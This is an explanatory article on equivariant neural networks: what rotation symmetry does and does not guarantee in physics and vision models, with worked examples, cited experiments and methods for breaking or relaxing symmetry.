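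### Do small rotation errors matter in simulations?

Small rotation errors often do little harm. Bigi and colleagues, citing earlier simulations, report that rotationally unconstrained models often work in molecular dynamics without special treatment. Predicting forces directly, instead of calculating them from an energy, is a more serious problem. Such forces need not conserve energy, so a simulated system can gradually heat up or cool down. Some unconstrained models have both faults. In the audit, two ORB models with the same main layers scored zero for rotation, but in a bond-stretching test of energy conservation, the model that calculated forces from the energy scored 0.82 and the one that predicted them directly scored 0.21.

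Abbott and colleagues checked whether rotation errors spoil the infrared and Raman spectra that PET predicts, which show how molecules absorb and scatter light as they vibrate. On 7,184 molecules, the average match with quantum-mechanical spectra was at least 0.994 out of 1. The poorly predicted spectra depended more on orientation than the others. In the worst case, the match ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 as the molecule turned. But averaging over 24 orientations appreciably improved only one of the poor spectra. The researchers traced the failures mainly to kinds of molecule that were rare in the training data. In these cases, sensitivity to orientation was probably a result of poor learning, and built-in symmetry alone would not have corrected the spectra.

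Rotation errors matter more when the correct answer depends on exact symmetry. In a body-centred cubic crystal, each atom has the same surroundings in opposite directions, so an equivariant model must predict zero force on it. Titanium is unstable in this structure at low temperatures, but a search that starts there can't reach a lower-energy arrangement because no force moves the atoms. When Bigi and colleagues ran this search with PET, a small error in the stress started a distortion, and the crystal settled into a more stable structure. This is useful for finding stable crystals but not for studying the original one. Averaging over rotations only delayed the change, but forcing the search to preserve the crystal's symmetry prevented it.

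They also ran the search on 256,963 other crystals. Software detected the original symmetry in 70 per cent of the final structures at a tolerance of 0.01 ångströms and in 88 per cent at 0.1 ångströms, which means many of the distortions were very small. For a version of PET with direct forces, the figures were 16 and 81 per cent. Even tiny distortions can affect automated work, because programs that calculate crystal vibrations often base their settings on the symmetry they detect.

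## What does equivariance guarantee about what a network has learned?

An exactly equivariant network is as accurate on a shifted or rotated input as on the original. Equivariance does not guarantee that the network is accurate, has learned the law behind the data, or can handle any other kind of change. Even the basic guarantee requires every layer to be exactly equivariant, which pixel grids and downsampling often prevent. The network's symmetry group must also include the motion being tested, so equivariance under rotations about the vertical axis guarantees nothing in a tilted frame. Finally, the correct answers must move with the inputs, which they do not if something relevant, such as the direction of gravity, stays fixed.

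### The proved benefit for learning

Equivariance can also reduce the number of training examples a model needs. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, split any model f into an equivariant part, which is the average of g⁻¹f(gx) over the group, and a remainder. Suppose that all versions of an input along its orbit are equally likely, and that the correct answers are equivariant apart from random noise. Then

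error of f = error of the equivariant part + average squared size of the remainder.

A network's output can be split into an equivariant part and a remainder. If we turn the outputs for all transformed copies of an input back to a common orientation, the remainder averages to zero, while the equivariant part and the noise-free answer stay constant. The cross term between the remainder and the equivariant part's error therefore vanishes, so removing the remainder lowers the mean squared error unless the remainder was already zero.

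For linear models, Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the size of the gain. Suppose that a model has d inputs, drawn from a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, and that we fit it by least squares to n examples whose answers contain noise of variance σ². If n is greater than d + 1, the expected gain is

σ² × dim A / (n − d − 1),

where dim A is the number of independent ways in which the weights can break the symmetry.

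If the order of 10 inputs does not matter, all ten weights must be equal. That leaves one free number, so dim A is 9, and with 31 examples the gain is 9σ²/20, or 0.45σ². Without the symmetry, the expected error above the noise is 10σ²/20, or 0.5σ², so averaging removes nine-tenths of it. If the only symmetry is that the sign of one input does not matter, dim A is 1 and the gain is 0.05σ². For the 2-by-2 layer that doubles vectors, rotation equivariance leaves two of the four weights free and halves the error above the noise.

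The theorem assumes that the inputs already cover all orientations evenly, so it is about learning from fewer examples, not about whether a network works in a new frame. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) extends the result to kernel methods.

Lawrence and colleagues show that averaging a trained model can increase its error if the inputs are unevenly spread. Suppose the correct answer is x₁, so the sign of x₂ does not matter, but x₁ and x₂ are almost equal in all the data. Noise in the training answers might then produce the model 3x₁ − 2x₂, which is accurate on such data because 3x − 2x = x. Averaging over the sign of x₂ leaves 3x₁, which is three times too large. A model restricted to x₁ from the start would learn a weight close to 1. Lawrence and colleagues prove that, in linear regression with enough examples, enforcing the symmetry during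 training always helps. With more input variables than examples, it can hurt even if the correct answer has the symmetry.

### Flat error before training

An untrained equivariant network has an error ratio of 1. For example, if the task is to double a vector, the layer aI + bJ with random weights a = −0.7 and b = 0.4 maps (1, 0) to (−0.7, 0.4), which is 2.73 away from the correct answer. It maps (0, 1) to (−0.4, −0.7), which is also off by 2.73. Hongbo Wang writes that "flatness transports competence, it does not manufacture it". Wang's 3D model had an error of 0.43 in every orientation, on a scale where persistence scores 1.

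### Two laws that fit the same orbit

Suppose a network is trained to predict a planet's acceleration from its position relative to a star. All the training orbits are circles of radius 1, on which the acceleration has size 1 and points towards the star. If the network is equivariant under rotations and reflections, its prediction must lie along the line to the star. The prediction's size can be any function h(r) of the distance r, and the training data determine only that h(1) = 1.

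An inverse-square law, h(r) = 1/r², and a spring law, h(r) = r, both fit these data perfectly in every orientation, but at a distance of 2 they predict accelerations of 0.25 and 2, respectively. The symmetry reduces the problem from finding a vector that could depend on three coordinates to finding a single function of distance, but it does not determine that function. Similarly, persistence worked just as well on the moved Lorenz data, although it contains none of the Lorenz equations.

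Wang's experiment with two objects that twist each other gives an example from trained networks. The twist depends on the direction from one object to the other. One equivariant model received no information about that direction, so it could not represent the interaction. Its error in the training orientations was 0.46, compared with 0.30 for the equivariant model that received the direction, but both had an error ratio of 1.00. The ordinary model's ratio was 11.7.

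### New arrangements and new sizes

A scene has more symmetries if its objects do not affect one another, because each can then move separately. Wang tested three networks on such scenes. Two processed each object separately, after subtracting its average position, and the third processed the whole scene at once. The table gives median error ratios over five runs.

| Network | Objects moved to new places | Objects turned separately |
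|---|---|---|
| Equivariant, one object at a time | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary, one object at a time | 1.00 | 16.7 |
| Ordinary, whole scene at once | 4.7 | 10.2 |

Processing the objects separately was enough to handle new positions, but only the equivariant layers handled new orientations. When objects interact, as in the twisting experiment, the guarantee covers only motions of the whole scene, so the network has to learn from data how the answer depends on the arrangement of the objects.

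Rigid motions do not change an object's size either. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models, including rotation-equivariant group-convolution networks, to predict properties such as shape, size and position from pictures. In one kind of test, the training pictures showed small and medium-sized objects and the test pictures showed large ones. All the models did poorly on such tests and tended to predict values within the training range. If only one property was outside that range, their predictions of the others stayed fairly accurate.

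An equivariant design sometimes helps with a change outside its group. In *Equivariance and generalization in neural networks*, Bulusu, Favoni and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks to predict two averages over a simulated physical field, stored on a grid of 60 by 4 points. On grids of other sizes, translation-equivariant networks were about a thousand times more accurate than networks that downsample. The equivariant networks ended with global average pooling, which suited the task because an average over the grid means the same thing at any size. In another task, finding a fault in the field, accuracy fell on larger grids although the networks had the same symmetry.

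### What an equivariant feature represents

Equivariance determines how a network's internal features change when the input moves, but not what they represent. Suppose a layer produces two vectors, v and w, which are a ball's velocity and displacement from a wall. We could change the weights so that the layer produces v + w and v − w instead, and change the next layer to undo this. The network's output would be the same and both new features would rotate correctly, but neither would be the velocity. The features of an untrained equivariant network also rotate correctly.

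The fault-finding task of Bulusu and colleagues shows that a learned feature can be misleading. The task uses fields of whole numbers on the links of a grid, which we can picture as flows through pipes. In a physically possible field, the flow into each grid point equals the flow out. The researchers created faulty fields by changing the flow along an open path, which breaks this rule at both ends. The networks had to tell faulty fields from correct ones, and the successful networks learned to detect only one end.

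The detector can do this task by recognizing only excesses or only shortages of flow. The grid wraps around at its edges, so the total flow into all points must equal the total flow out, and an excess at one point requires a shortage somewhere else. The detector shifts exactly with the field, but it is not a general test of flow conservation because it misses half of the violations.

### When the network has the wrong symmetry

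Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, distinguish three relationships between a network's symmetry and its task. For an input x and a transformation g, equivariance is

- correct if gx occurs in the data and its answer is the transformed answer for x,
- incorrect if gx occurs but has a different answer,
- extrinsic if gx never occurs.

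Under a half-turn, equivariance is correct for a 0, which stays a 0, and incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. It is extrinsic for a 4, because an upside-down 4 is not a digit.

Incorrect equivariance puts a lower limit on a network's error. An invariant classifier must give the same label to every input on an orbit, so its best option is the most common true label. If an orbit contains 60 sixes and 40 nines, the classifier makes at least 40 mistakes. The minimum error for the whole task is the sum of these minimums over all orbits.

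Wang and colleagues tested this on printed digits, using a network that is invariant under quarter-turns and mirror images. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| | 6 | 9 | All digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.9 | 96.1 | 96.6 |
| Invariant network | 63.1 | 76.2 | 92.5 |
| Limit, if a turned 9 is exactly a 6 | 50 | 50 | 90 |

The invariant network did better than the limit, probably because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. On handwritten digits, it also lost almost 7 points on the 2s because a mirrored 2 can look like a 5.

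When the output is a number or a vector, the minimum mean squared error is a variance. Suppose people throw balls equally often in every horizontal direction and a steady wind pushes each ball 1 metre east. A network that is equivariant under turns about the vertical, and has no input for the wind, can predict the push only relative to the direction of the throw. Relative to the throw, the push points equally often in every direction and averages to zero, so the best such network predicts no push and has a mean squared error of 1 square metre.

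Extrinsic equivariance does not contradict any data, but it can make a task harder. Let class A contain the points (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and class B the points (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1). The sign of the third coordinate separates the classes. A linear classifier that is invariant to this sign can use only the other two coordinates, and no straight line separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0).

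Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with a simulated robot that had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. Their equivariant network treated mirror images alike, so it could not distinguish left from right directly. It could still learn to tell the two sides of the workspace apart, because each side had its own five shades of grey. It succeeded in 71.5 per cent of trials, compared with 99.5 per cent for an ordinary network.

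### Testing whether the data have the symmetry

Lawrence and colleagues' test for preferred orientations identified rotated QM9 molecules with 98.3 per cent accuracy and rotated ModelNet40 shapes with 93.9 per cent accuracy. An accuracy of 50 per cent would mean the dataset has no preferred orientation. But a strong preference does not show whether equivariance will help.

On ModelNet40, an ordinary network trained without augmentation classified 78.1 per cent of the original test shapes correctly. Rotating the training shapes lowered this to 62.0 per cent, and an equivariant network scored 60.1 per cent. On another set of molecules, QM7b, rotating the training data nearly halved the error in predicting the dipole moment, a vector that describes how charge is distributed. The equivariant network's error was even lower, although these molecules have strongly preferred orientations too.

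Lawrence and colleagues also tried to predict each answer from the input's orientation alone, which helps to explain the difference. On ModelNet40, accuracy was 12.5 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent after random rotation, so orientation contains some information about the type of object. For the QM9 properties they tested, orientation reduced the error by only 2 to 5 per cent. Small groups of neighbouring atoms also had much weaker preferred orientations than whole molecules, and the detection test was only 65.9 per cent accurate on them. This may be why equivariant layers help with molecules stored in a standard pose.

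Cholaquidis, Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues (2026), in *Testing invariance under parameterized group actions*, developed a statistical test for mirror symmetry when nobody knows where the mirror is. If the data spread by a different amount along each principal axis, any mirror must line up with these axes. In three dimensions, this leaves at most seven reflections to check, including those that flip two or three axes at once. For each one, the test compares the data with their mirror image along several random directions and corrects for having estimated the mirror from the same data.

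Both tests use only the inputs. A set of upright photographs fails a rotation test, even though turning a photograph of a dog upside down doesn't change its correct label. Testing the rule that connects inputs to answers requires answers for transformed inputs. Wang describes a way to do this for a system that can be run on any input. A computer adjusts a candidate transformation until applying it to the system's input gives the same result as applying it to the system's output. Training an ordinary network to respect the symmetries found this way removed 54 per cent of its excess error in new orientations.

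### Symmetric inputs force symmetric outputs

Even the right symmetry can prevent a network from giving the observed answer. If a transformation g leaves an input x unchanged, then

g f(x) = f(gx) = f(x),

so g must leave the output unchanged too. Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020), in *Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with four points. An equivariant network quickly learned to move the corners of a rectangle to the corners of a square. No amount of training taught such a network to turn the square into the rectangle.

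Suppose the network should stretch the square into a wide rectangle, moving the corner at (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5). A quarter-turn leaves the square unchanged but makes the rectangle tall, with a corner at (0.5, 1.5), and the network has no information that favours wide over tall. The average of the two corners is (1, 1), so a network that minimises squared error leaves the square as it is. The network of Smidt and colleagues instead predicted a distribution over directions, which had two equal peaks.

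Xie and Smidt distinguish two causes of such failures. In explicit symmetry breaking, the law favours a direction, as when a wind blows. In spontaneous symmetry breaking, the law is symmetric but the individual outcomes are not. For example, a straight rod under pressure can buckle left or right, and the two outcomes are symmetric only as a pair. Random measurement errors can also make a symmetric answer look asymmetric, in which case the equivariance constraint helps by removing noise.

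### Adding the missing direction or relaxing the constraint

If the law depends on a particular direction, we can give the network that direction as an input. Given an arrow that points up the page, a rotation-invariant network can distinguish a 6 from a 9. Its answer stays the same if we rotate the digit and the arrow together, but can change if we rotate only the digit. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) shows that an ordinary invariant network is equivalent to one that receives such an arrow but ignores it.

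*Learning Physical Dynamics with Subequivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2022) includes gravity in the layers of a network that simulates physical objects. This reduces the network's symmetry from all rotations to those that leave the direction of gravity unchanged. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) generalises the idea to any subgroup by adding one input, the same for every example, chosen to reduce the network's symmetry to that subgroup.

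Researchers can use training to search for missing information when they don't know what it is. Smidt and colleagues gave the square-to-rectangle network an extra input that started at zero, then alternated between adjusting the weights and adjusting this input to reduce the error. Because the error depends on the target rectangle as well as the input square, reducing it can make the extra input asymmetric. The learned input distinguished the x-axis from the y-axis, which was the information the network had lacked.

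When a rod can buckle either way, no single forecast is right, but a network can predict a distribution over the outcomes. *Equivariant Flow Matching for Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcation Problems* (2025) starts from random values whose distribution is symmetric and transforms them with an equivariant network. The resulting distribution is also symmetric, even though each sample can be asymmetric.

The equivariance constraint can also be relaxed. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) replaces the single filter in a group convolution with several, which the network can mix differently in each orientation. Using fewer filters imposes a stronger symmetry. The mixing weights can also show where the symmetry fails, and *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (2023) uses them to find preferred directions in turbulence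 and changes of symmetry in crystals. A network that stays relaxed is no longer guaranteed an error ratio of 1.

Some methods relax the constraint only during training. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) describes one that adds an unconstrained path beside each equivariant layer and gradually reduces the path's contribution to zero, so that the finished network is exactly equivariant. The extra paths can greatly increase the computing resources needed for training, and the paper proposes position codes as an alternative that needs fewer.

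### Tests for learned structure

Only tests whose results are not determined by symmetry can show what an equivariant network has learned. The simplest compares the trained network's error in the original frame with the errors of persistence (predicting no change) and of the same network before training. If the trained network does no better than these baselines, its error ratio of 1 between frames has no practical value.

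Long rollouts, in which a network's forecasts become its next inputs, reveal errors that are small in a single step. In one of Wang's planning tasks with simulated 3D point clouds, a predictor trained only on single steps had drifted far from the correct internal code after six steps. With training on longer forecasts, the planner achieved 40 per cent of the needed rotation, up from 17 per cent. Rollouts are useful for measuring how fast the error grows. An equivariant network's error ratio stays at 1 for any number of steps, because a chain of equivariant steps is also equivariant.

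A rollout is informative only if it reaches states where the possible laws differ. In the planet example, the inverse-square law and the spring law both keep the planet on the training circle. If the planet instead starts at a distance of 1, moving at right angles to the line to the star at a speed of 1.2 rather than 1, it travels out to a distance of 2.57 under the inverse-square law but only 1.2 under the spring law.

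Changing a physical parameter can also be a strong test, if the parameter affects the rule that the network must learn. Bulusu and colleagues trained their networks at a single value of the chemical potential, which controls how many particles the field contains. The predictions stayed accurate at lower values, and on large grids they showed a phase transition that was absent from the training data. But the chemical potential only changes which fields occur and does not appear in the formulas for the two averages. The networks had learned formulas that worked on unfamiliar fields, without needing to learn how the chemical potential affects the physics.

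In the planet example, conserving angular momentum doesn't show that a network has learned the correct law, because every network with the required symmetry predicts an acceleration along the line to the star and therefore conserves angular momentum even before training. Each network also conserves some form of energy, because the size of the acceleration depends only on distance. The test must therefore use the true energy, which for a planet of unit mass is v²/2 − 1/r, where v is its speed and r is its distance from the star. With a starting speed of 1.2, the true energy is initially −0.28. Under the spring law, it falls to −0.33 by the time the planet reaches its greatest distance, which shows that the law is wrong.

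We can test what an internal feature does by changing it and leaving the others alone. Rotating all the features of a layer together is uninformative, because the output must rotate with them whatever they represent. If a number inside the planet network encodes distance, we can replace its value at a distance of 1 with its value at a distance of 2 and check whether the predicted acceleration falls to a quarter. In the fault-finding network, we can set the detector's response to zero at the one end it recognises. If the network then classifies the faulty field as correct, it relied on that response. If its answer stays the same, some other feature also carries the information.
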